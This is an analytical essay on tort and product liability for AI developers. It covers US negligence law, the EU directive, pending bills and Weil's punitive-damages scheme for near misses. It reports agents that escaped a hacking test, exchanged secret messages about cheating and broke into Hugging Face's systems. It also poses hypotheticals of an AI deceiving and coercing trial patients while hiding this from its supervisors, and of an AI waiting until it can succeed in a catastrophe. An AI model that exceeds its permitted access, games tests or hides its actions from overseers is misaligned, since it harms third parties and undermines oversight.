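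The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical firm. Suppose the firm proves that a rival would have caused the same $500 billion accident, and everybody therefore excuses it completely. The victims have still lost $500 billion, and the firm still has its earnings from the technology. The rival owes nothing, because it did not cause the accident. If the excuse cancelled the firm's debt as well as its blame, the victims would go uncompensated because more than one company had been willing to endanger them. Strict liability avoids this result because it applies whether or not the firm is to blame.

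### Many hands and organised irresponsibility

When thousands of people contribute to a disaster, it can be hard to say who is responsible. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Before BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, managers let engineers use riskier pipes than the company's standards allowed. A contractor used a cementing procedure that was known to be flawed, and supervisors ignored early warnings about equipment. The federal regulator granted many exceptions, partly because it had to promote drilling as well as police it. Each failure was much less serious than the spill, so even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the total blame seems too small for the damage.

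In the 1980s, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck described a related problem, which he called organised irresponsibility. People made identifiable mistakes at BP's well, but in Beck's account a society can produce serious dangers even when everyone follows the rules. Regulators may license factories one at a time, and courts may require proof that a particular factory injured a particular person, while nobody answers for the total pollution. One of his examples was a Bavarian glassworks accused of polluting the area around it. Other glassworks nearby released the same pollutants, which made it harder to hold any one of them responsible.

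AI companies could end up in the same position. The White House accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each could keep every promise in it and pass its own safety tests while the industry as a whole moved faster than safety research.

Investors, customers and governments also contribute to the race. Thompson's tests for individuals are a reasonable guide to how much blame each deserves: whether they helped cause the harm, knew or should have known about the danger, and could have acted differently. Someone whose pension fund owns a few shares in Microsoft has almost no control over OpenAI, while a large investor that demands faster releases has much more. Most customers, like the bandits who take one bean, each contribute very little, and they also know little about the risk. But a government department or large bank can insist on evidence of safety before it buys.

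The excuse that rivals would take the same risk anyway is weakest when a government makes it. A single company cannot make its rivals slow down, but the US government could limit every American developer at once. It could use the excuse only about foreign rivals, and it can negotiate with their governments. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down, so his administration bears some responsibility for the pace of development.

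But a government's share of the blame doesn't reduce the developer's, because blame has no fixed total. If two gunmen kill a man together, each is guilty of murder. Damages do have a fixed total, since they have to add up to the harm, so one party can pay less if another pays more.

### Can a company itself be blamed?

Some philosophers think a company can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an AI model. They agree to release it if it has passed its tests, its safeguards work and the company can monitor its use. Each director doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, and the company releases a model that all three directors think is unsafe.

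The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that sometimes a group is responsible but no member is, which he calls a problem of "no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think this conclusion is hasty and comes mainly from how people look for individual responsibility. In the example, each director could have voted against a procedure that allowed such a result, or objected once it was clear. Thompson would also look for whoever designed the procedure or failed to change it.

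Thompson does not think courts need to settle whether a company is a moral agent before fining it. Either way, the fine can compensate victims and deter carelessness. But the people who bear the penalty may not be the ones who made the decision. A large fine may fall mainly on shareholders who knew nothing about the model, while the directors who released it keep their jobs. According to Pringle, Bessent called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". That is more specific than blaming OpenAI, but investigators would still have to find out which managers approved the test and who could have stopped it.

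## What can AI developers be made to pay for under present law?

American courts can already make an AI developer pay if its carelessness kills or injures people or damages their property. Victims have a much weaker claim if they lose only money, or if an AI agent broke into their computers and no human intended it. An AI agent is software that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out by itself, for example by running code or logging into websites. Congress has passed no law on liability for such agents, so judges mostly apply state tort law that developed around railways, factories and consumer goods.

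### A negligence claim, step by step

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, RAND, 2024) explains this liability to developers and policymakers. It covers large-scale harm caused by AI models and by people using them. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win a negligence case against the developer, her family must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused her death, and that courts award damages for this kind of harm.

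Duty is usually the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish. A company owes reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, including people who have never dealt with it. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, frontier AI developers already have considerable liability exposure for this reason. The duty covers how they develop, store and release a model, so a developer could be liable for carelessly letting one be stolen.

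To prove a breach, the family must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes, much as in the economic model, and look at what other companies in the industry do. Skipping the invented firm's precaution would look unreasonable by that test, but a court can't observe the 1% and 0.5% chances of an accident. Hyperdimensional's 2025 essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that lawyers have long struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because it is unclear what standard of care applies to them.

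The best evidence about risk is often in the developer's own test records. If a developer finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway, those records become the claimant's best evidence. Ramakrishnan warns in a later article that the threat of liability can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers, although society relies heavily on them to find these. A court may also treat a failure to test as careless, but the claimant then has to prove what the tests would have found. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules can fully solve this problem.

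Causation has two parts. The family must first show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had been careful. The developer may reply that the criminal would simply have used a rival's model. This argument is a weak moral excuse, but it could succeed in court if an equally capable model with no safeguards was free to download, because the patient might then have died even if the developer had included the safeguard it left out.

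The harm must also be closely enough connected to the carelessness. The developer will blame the criminal, because someone else's deliberate crime can sometimes break that connection. American courts generally reject this defence when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by a burglar. Similarly, a developer whose tests showed that its model could break into computer networks would struggle to argue that the attack on the hospital was unforeseeable.

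Finally, compensation depends on the kind of harm. The family can claim for the patient's death, and the hospital can claim for ruined equipment. A supplier that lost a month of sales because the hospital closed will usually get nothing. Under the economic loss rule, a negligent company generally does not owe strangers for purely financial losses, because one accident could otherwise lead to an endless chain of claims. Congress made an exception for oil spills, which is why fishermen could claim lost income after Deepwater Horizon, but it has not made one for AI.

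This rule could matter more than bankruptcy in a large cyberattack, where most of the harm might be lost business. Suppose injuries and property damage make up only $50 billion of the invented firm's $500 billion accident. The precaution saves the firm $0.25 billion a year in expected damages under strict liability and $0.5 billion under negligence. Since it costs $1 billion, the firm skips it under either rule, even if it could pay for all the harm.

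### Is an AI model a product?

Under product liability law, an injured person may not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack and explodes, the manufacturer pays, however good its inspections were. Software companies have mostly escaped such claims. According to Hyperdimensional, it was hard to prove that something intangible had caused physical harm, and developers sold their software under contracts that disclaimed all liability.

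In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). The ruling gave the claimant a chance to prove her case, but it did not decide whether the chatbot was defective, and other courts don't have to follow it.

Even if courts agree that an AI model is a product, victims may gain less than they expect, because strict liability survives mainly for manufacturing defects. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Third Restatement, an influential 1998 guide for American judges, defines these as departures from the product's own design. A cracked bottle differs from the other bottles, but a copy of an AI model that misbehaves is usually identical to every other copy, so the victim has to challenge the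 design itself. Under the Restatement, judges then weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, a test that Hyperdimensional describes as closer to negligence than to strict liability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. An independent review found that several hundred agents had exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on the test, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI attributed the incident to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

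Hugging Face is the obvious claimant. It could argue that OpenAI was negligent, but a court might regard the main costs of being hacked (investigators, staff time and system repairs) as purely financial losses. It is also debatable whether tampering with data counts as property damage.

Negligence law can hold a careless company liable, but usually not for purely financial losses. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim of hacking sue over financial losses of at least $5,000. But it covers only intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. California's hacking law similarly requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. A victim who loses only money in a break-in caused by a company's carelessness may therefore be unable to recover it under either negligence or hacking law.

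Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action. Nvidia, which had agreed to buy the company, sells chips to OpenAI and may not have wanted a court fight with a customer. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has ever hacked it, but it claims the right to sue under California's unfair competition law because it spent its own staff time and resources dealing with the incident (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

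LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. Such an order could make OpenAI more careful, but it would not compensate Hugging Face.

LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI may test a new California law. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on this rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). To establish liability, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused somebody to access them. OpenAI could accept responsibility for its agents' actions but deny that it knew what they were doing. If the court accepts this argument, the new law will help victims much less than it seems to.

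LASST also alleges that OpenAI switched off safeguards that restrict harmful hacking and then failed to supervise the agents closely. A developer may need to switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do without them, so doing so is not necessarily careless. But it makes secure isolation and close supervision much more important, and in this case the isolation did not contain the agents.

OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" and was still fighting it in November. According to Dickinson Wright, the company points to its published technical report, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that fell short of its safety standards. It did all of this after the break-in, so these steps are weak evidence of whether it was careful beforehand.

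Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI too, along with Sam Altman personally. The attorney general wants a temporary order that would, among other things, bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. He relies on consumer protection law, which lets a state act without first finding a hacked company willing to sue.

### Two incidents with even weaker claims

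Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). The department was the main victim, and the federal government could in principle sue Anthropic. But the applications may have taken up only a few hours of staff time, and filling in a public form may not count as unauthorized access. Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's AI task force, said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems.

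That remedy is probably worth more to the government than damages would be. Compensatory damages depend on the actual harm, so they are tiny for a near miss, no matter how much worse it could have been.

In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, to stop accepting new users for a time. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI has said that it is investigating.

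A claimant would need stronger evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI, and the company's own logs are the obvious source. American courts can order a defendant to hand over such records, but only after the claimant has filed a plausible case. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity. Without that notice, some of them might never have known whom to sue, so Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure is a practical one.

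### When a customer runs the agent

When a developer tests an agent it has built, it also sets the task, decides what the agent can access and supervises it. There is no customer to blame, and the victims have signed no contract with the developer. Once a business buys the agent, several parties share control. Dickinson Wright lists the developer, the vendor that packages the agent, the business that gives it passwords and a task, and the employee who starts it, perhaps without telling anybody.

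Courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between AI developers and users. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Bloomberg that it is still unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

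The business that runs the agent is the easiest to hold liable. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was effectively a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. American agency law also treats a computer program as its user's instrument, so a company cannot blame its software the way it might blame a disobedient employee. The supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied an employer's AI hiring tool.

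Developers can move this liability to their customers by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Contract terms like these don't bind outsiders. Suppose a small company's AI agent does $10 million of damage to a stranger's property because the developer trained it carelessly and the company supervised it badly. The stranger can sue both. The contract matters afterwards, when the developer and the company settle who bears the cost. If the company has also promised to reimburse the developer, the company may end up paying the whole $10 million.

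Contract terms that shift losses from the developer to the customer can be sensible if the customer is in the best position to prevent the accident. A business can restrict an AI agent's access to its systems and have someone check the agent's work, but it can't retrain the model. A large bank may be able to negotiate different terms, but a small company has to accept the developer's terms or do without the product. The developer then has less reason to fix faults that only it can fix.

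Contract terms protect a developer least in a catastrophe. If a small company has promised to reimburse the developer for damage its AI agent causes, and the agent causes $10 billion of damage, that promise is worth no more than the company's assets. The victims will pursue the developer for the rest, and some states let them collect the full amount from any one of the parties at fault.

Some banks are passing the risk on to individual customers who let other companies' AI agents into their accounts. When a senator asked who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorized transfer, a nominee for a senior US Treasury post declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

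### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Under the directive, a manufacturer has to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if they can't prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume it, and the manufacturer then has to show otherwise.

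Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees the revision as a sign that lawmakers now recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. The directive also stops a company from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person. The previous directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at €70 million or more, and the new one drops that option.

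But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore get nothing under it. The directive also covers only products that the manufacturer has put on the market or into service, so harm from a developer's own tests is likely to fall outside it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

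Manufacturers keep another defence that could matter for AI. In most cases, they can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. EU countries can choose to remove this defence. AI companies often admit that they don't fully understand their models, so some may try to use the defence where it remains. They will find this harder for any kind of misbehaviour that a rival has already described in public.

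Victims the directive does not cover must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make these cases easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system to do harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

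### Did the laboratories ask for an exemption?

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent accused AI companies of wanting the government to give them a "liability shield" while they warn that their technology might destroy the world. In the remarks Pringle reports, he did not name a company or cite a specific request. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

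Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill does not fit Bessent's description. After the draft leaked, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Common law, which judges develop case by case, includes most of tort law.

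The draft would still override, or preempt, some state laws on AI safety. A broadly worded preemption clause can shield companies from liability even if that was not the intent. Cimino cited federal laws on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents, but these had opposite effects on victims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that federal control of nuclear safety did not block a jury's award against a nuclear company. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocked patients' claims that the device was unsafe. The clause's exact wording therefore matters much more than a general promise to respect state law.

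On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for AI legislation and opposed broad preemption, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He was making a more general point, but it is also a good argument for liability. The economic case for liability rests on the same assumption, since the threat of damages can't reduce the risk if a developer's choices don't affect it.

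OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each new level of capability (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). A company can support such a rule and still deny that it owes anything for past harm, as OpenAI does in the LASST case.

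A serious argument for limiting liability is that full liability might stop a useful product from being sold if it benefits millions of people but its developer keeps only a small part of that benefit. Hyperdimensional observes that many successful American technologies have had some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. But for vaccines, the government also set up a fund to compensate people injured by them. An exemption for AI developers without such a fund would leave the victims to pay.

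Refusing an exemption doesn't make anyone liable, either. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". But Dickinson Wright argues that many existing rules already apply to rogue agents. The two positions are closer than they seem. Weil's warning is most convincing for computer break-ins that cause only financial losses, because hacking laws usually require intent. If an agent injures someone or destroys property, the victim can at least sue for negligence.

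Clayton said in October that if a company's AI product hacks a website, "you are responsible". His task force had already warned developers that it would not tolerate slow reporting or inadequate repairs. These statements may persuade companies to cooperate with the government, but they don't give victims any new right to sue. The task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027.

### Bills before Congress

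The AI Agent Accountability Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would address the problem of intent. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to add reasonable safeguards. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. The federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop developers and operators from committing such offences, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

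After the incidents of 2026, every frontier AI developer has reason to know that agents can hack, so most cases against developers would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help people an AI system harmed in some other way, such as by helping a terrorist make a weapon.

Hawley also sponsors the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Hawley's office, and let victims sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A business customer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. That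 might weaken the "solely responsible" clause, depending on what courts considered unreasonable. States could still pass stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers from some claims when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. It would also override state liability laws on the subject, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. A patient harmed by an AI system's bad advice might then be able to sue only the doctor who relied on it.

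| Law or proposal | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on the autonomy defence | They can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for hacking if they failed to add reasonable safeguards | Announced in October 2026; pending |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for defective AI systems as products | Introduced in 2025; pending |
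| Trahan's draft | Liable even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Lummis's bill | Protected from some claims when professionals use their products | Introduced in 2025; pending |
| Anthropic's draft | Some state safety laws overridden; state common law on liability kept | Discussion draft, which Anthropic plans to revise |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. That may help Trahan's draft, but President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could veto it. He might find it harder to veto the Hawley-Murphy bill, because it has a Republican sponsor and would write his own officials' view of who is responsible into law.

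## Can punitive damages reach harm too large to compensate?

AI developers can't pay for harm that exceeds what they own, even if the law makes them easier to sue. Gabriel Weil proposes collecting punitive damages before a catastrophe happens, in lawsuits over near misses. A near miss here is an accident small enough for the developer to pay for, but one that shows a far larger accident could have happened.

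### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes two main changes to American law. Courts would hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable. They would also award punitive damages after a near miss, even if nobody at the company had acted maliciously or recklessly. These damages would cover the developer's uninsurable risk, meaning the risk of harm too large for the company or any insurer to pay for.

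*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives some people, coerces others and hides this from its human supervisors. The patients fall ill and sue. In Weil's calculation, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe doing $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk was therefore $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

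The company presumably thought the system would follow its instructions, or it would not have used the system. The company therefore had no good reason to be confident that a failure would stay within one clinical trial.

This proposal builds on an older rule from Polinsky and Shavell (1998), who argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Under this rule, a polluter whom victims can rarely identify should pay a multiple of the harm. A developer that causes a catastrophe escapes most of its liability even if it is identified, because it runs out of money. Multiplying the damages for the catastrophe would achieve nothing, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages to a smaller accident instead.

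This goes well beyond the original rule, which makes a polluter pay extra for harm it did to people who never sued. Weil would make a developer pay for harm that nobody suffered.

### Weil's formula

One AI system may injure many people in different ways, and some of these injuries reveal more about the risk of catastrophe than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

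S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | In the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| S | The plaintiff's punitive damages | $20 million |
| N | The expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate | $2 billion |
| CP | The harm this plaintiff suffered | $100,000 |
| CT | The total expected harm that the developer could pay for | $10 million |
| EP | How much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer prevents this plaintiff's kind of injury | Equal to EA |
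| EA | The average of this figure across all the injuries | Equal to EP |

EP and EA are elasticities, which compare one percentage change with another. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose the AI system in the clinical trial also prints wrong dates on some appointment letters, and the patients who miss treatment as a result suffer as much total harm as those it deceived. Preventing deception has an elasticity of 1 and correcting the dates has an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion, and the patients given wrong dates would share the remaining $0.33 billion. The developer therefore has much more reason to prevent deception, the failure more closely connected to a catastrophe.

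The formula also removes most of the reward for preventing only small accidents. If the developer halves CT but leaves N unchanged, each remaining dollar of injury carries twice the punitive damages, so the expected total of punitive damages stays the same.

This works only if CT is the harm the developer could have expected beforehand. If the trial had only an even chance of going wrong, CT is $5 million and each patient should receive $40 million. Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which is easier, but the developer would then face an expected bill of only $1 billion for a $2 billion risk.

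### The invented firm after a near miss

A hypothetical firm has $20 billion in assets, and its technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion accident. Victims could not collect $480 billion of their losses, so their expected uncompensated loss is $4.8 billion a year. If there is a 50% chance of a related near miss each year, courts would have to award punitive damages of $9.6 billion for each one, an amount the firm can pay, to cover that expected loss.

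If the $1 billion precaution halves the chance of both the near miss and the catastrophe, it saves the firm $2.4 billion a year in expected punitive damages. It saves another $0.1 billion a year because the firm is less likely to lose everything in the catastrophe. The total is $2.5 billion a year, the same as the precaution would be worth to a firm that could pay for the whole accident.

If near misses occur with only a 10% probability, punitive damages for each must be $48 billion, which the firm cannot pay. The table leaves out compensation for the near misses themselves.

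| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed | What the firm can pay | Yearly value of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9.6 billion | $9.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $48 billion | $20 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 5% | $96 billion | $20 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1% | $480 billion | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |

The firm still has just enough reason to spend $1 billion on the precaution at 10%, but not at 5%. When near misses are rare, the problem Weil set out to solve returns, because the developer can't pay the punitive damages either.

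A smaller award may sometimes be enough. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that scaling up damages to offset the chance of escaping liability is "almost never necessary" to deter people properly. When near misses have a 50% probability, any award above $3.6 billion would persuade the hypothetical firm to take the precaution. But the firm would then expect to pay only about $2 billion a year in total, including the precaution, for an activity that costs society $3.5 billion. If the technology earned $3 billion a year, the firm would keep running it even though it cost society more than it earned.

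### The case for strict liability

A plaintiff must win the case before a court can add punitive damages. Under negligence, the plaintiff must usually identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. In his interview with Filan, Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether the driver could have used a smaller car. Weil expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a developer should have built a different kind of AI.

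Weil therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying certain advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. This legal category covers activities that remain very risky even when people are careful, and it carries strict liability. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

To decide whether an activity belongs in this category, judges consider how large its risk is, how far care can reduce that risk, and how valuable and unusual the activity is. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), frontier AI could conceivably qualify because only a few companies develop it and the risks may be very large. But courts rarely add activities to the category, and they tend not to apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once a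 dangerous object has left its control.

Ramakrishnan has since argued at length against strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity unusual. He also worries about losing useful products. Suppose a user asks a model for code that is probably harmless but that a criminal could misuse. A strictly liable developer would have a strong reason to make the model refuse, because the developer would pay for any misuse but receive only part of the benefit.

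Weil would solve this with subsidies for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not reduce the developer's incentive to block that particular code. A government would have to subsidise specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which would take a lot of expertise. This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything an AI model does. It is a weaker objection to liability for a model that deceives or attacks people on its own initiative, because preventing that behaviour would sacrifice little benefit.

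For such cases, Ramakrishnan instead proposes changing negligence law so that if a model does something closely resembling a serious crime, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. The patients in Weil's example would then need to show little more than that the AI system deceived or coerced them and that this injured them. Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's view that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a model, arguing that a court could find that releasing it despite a large remaining risk was itself careless.

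His other argument is Shavell's point that negligence can give a stronger incentive than strict liability when a firm could not pay in full. He imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets that could cause $200 billion of harm:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

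Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which brings its total expected cost to $60 million. Under negligence, it would pay $50 million for the advanced programme if this protected it from liability. But the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, and neither rule would make the developer buy it. Even with no safety programme, the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, or 2% of $5 billion.

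Ramakrishnan's example therefore supports negligence over ordinary strict liability, but it also shows why Weil wants punitive damages. If near misses were common enough that the developer could afford each award, it would take the missing $195 billion into account, and the comprehensive programme would be worth buying.

### What if no near miss comes first?

An AI system might do nothing alarming until it causes a catastrophe. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers and their insurers are confident that a failure would happen this way. Requiring insurance would not fully solve the problem, because an insurer that expects no punitive damages has no reason to charge for them.

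Weil does not think courts need many cases, though. If a legislature has announced the rule in advance, a developer only has to think a near miss is likely. He told Filan that an AI system might reveal itself early because it has narrow goals, doesn't mind being caught, or tries to seize power and fails.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before they had the ability, or perhaps any inclination, to do catastrophic harm, which is evidence that near misses happen. It is also evidence that smaller accidents would precede a disaster caused by hacking agents. It is much weaker evidence that they would precede a disaster caused by an AI system that can recognise when it is too weak to succeed and waits.

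A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil's formula is meant to discourage this, but it stops working when the awards exceed what the developer owns. Suppose the hypothetical firm cuts the chance of a near miss from 50% to 10% while the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1%. Under the formula, each near miss should now carry $48 billion in punitive damages, but the firm can pay only $20 billion. Its expected punitive damages therefore fall from $4.8 billion a year to $2 billion.

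That saves the firm $2.8 billion a year, more than the $2.5 billion it would save by halving both risks. The elasticities do not help, since they only determine how to divide money among plaintiffs. A firm could save the same amount by hiding near misses from the people harmed. Weil's scheme therefore needs someone outside the company to find out about accidents, or it may reward developers for hiding them.

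### Can a jury put a price on the risk?

To calculate N, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. Weil suggests using tests of the AI system to examine one route to catastrophe at a time. Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance that a system could disable a power grid and a 1% chance that it would do so if it could. If the attack would do $1 trillion of harm, this route adds $500 million to N. The total for all the routes experts have studied is a minimum, because they will have missed some.

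N is the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the developer trained or released the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. The jury must therefore use the accident as a clue to what the developer should have known, without treating it as proof that disaster was likely. People find this hard. The evidence would often come from the developer's own tests, so the threat of liability could again discourage testing.

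Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, even an unstated one. A regulator has to make the estimate before a system is released, while a jury can make it after seeing how the system failed. He also told Filan that juries need not be precise. If their errors are not biased in one direction, a developer will still expect to pay roughly the right amount.

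But juries' mistakes cancel out only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award against the hypothetical firm is $9.6 billion, and juries award $96 billion one time in ten and nothing the other nine. The average award is correct, but the firm can pay only $20 billion of the $96 billion, so it pays $2 billion on average. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of ten, so awards could vary at least this much.

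Punitive damages can also become too large to pay even if the jury makes no mistake. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would add $80 billion to N. A one-in-a-thousand chance would add $80 trillion, which no company could pay. Punitive damages can therefore make a developer pay for a small chance of catastrophe, but they work less well as that chance grows.

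American tort law values death differently than regulators do. When someone is killed, relatives can sue for what they have lost, but almost no state counts the value of the victim's life to the victim. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a sudden and painless human extinction at zero, because nobody would survive to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rule this way, but he still wants states to change it.

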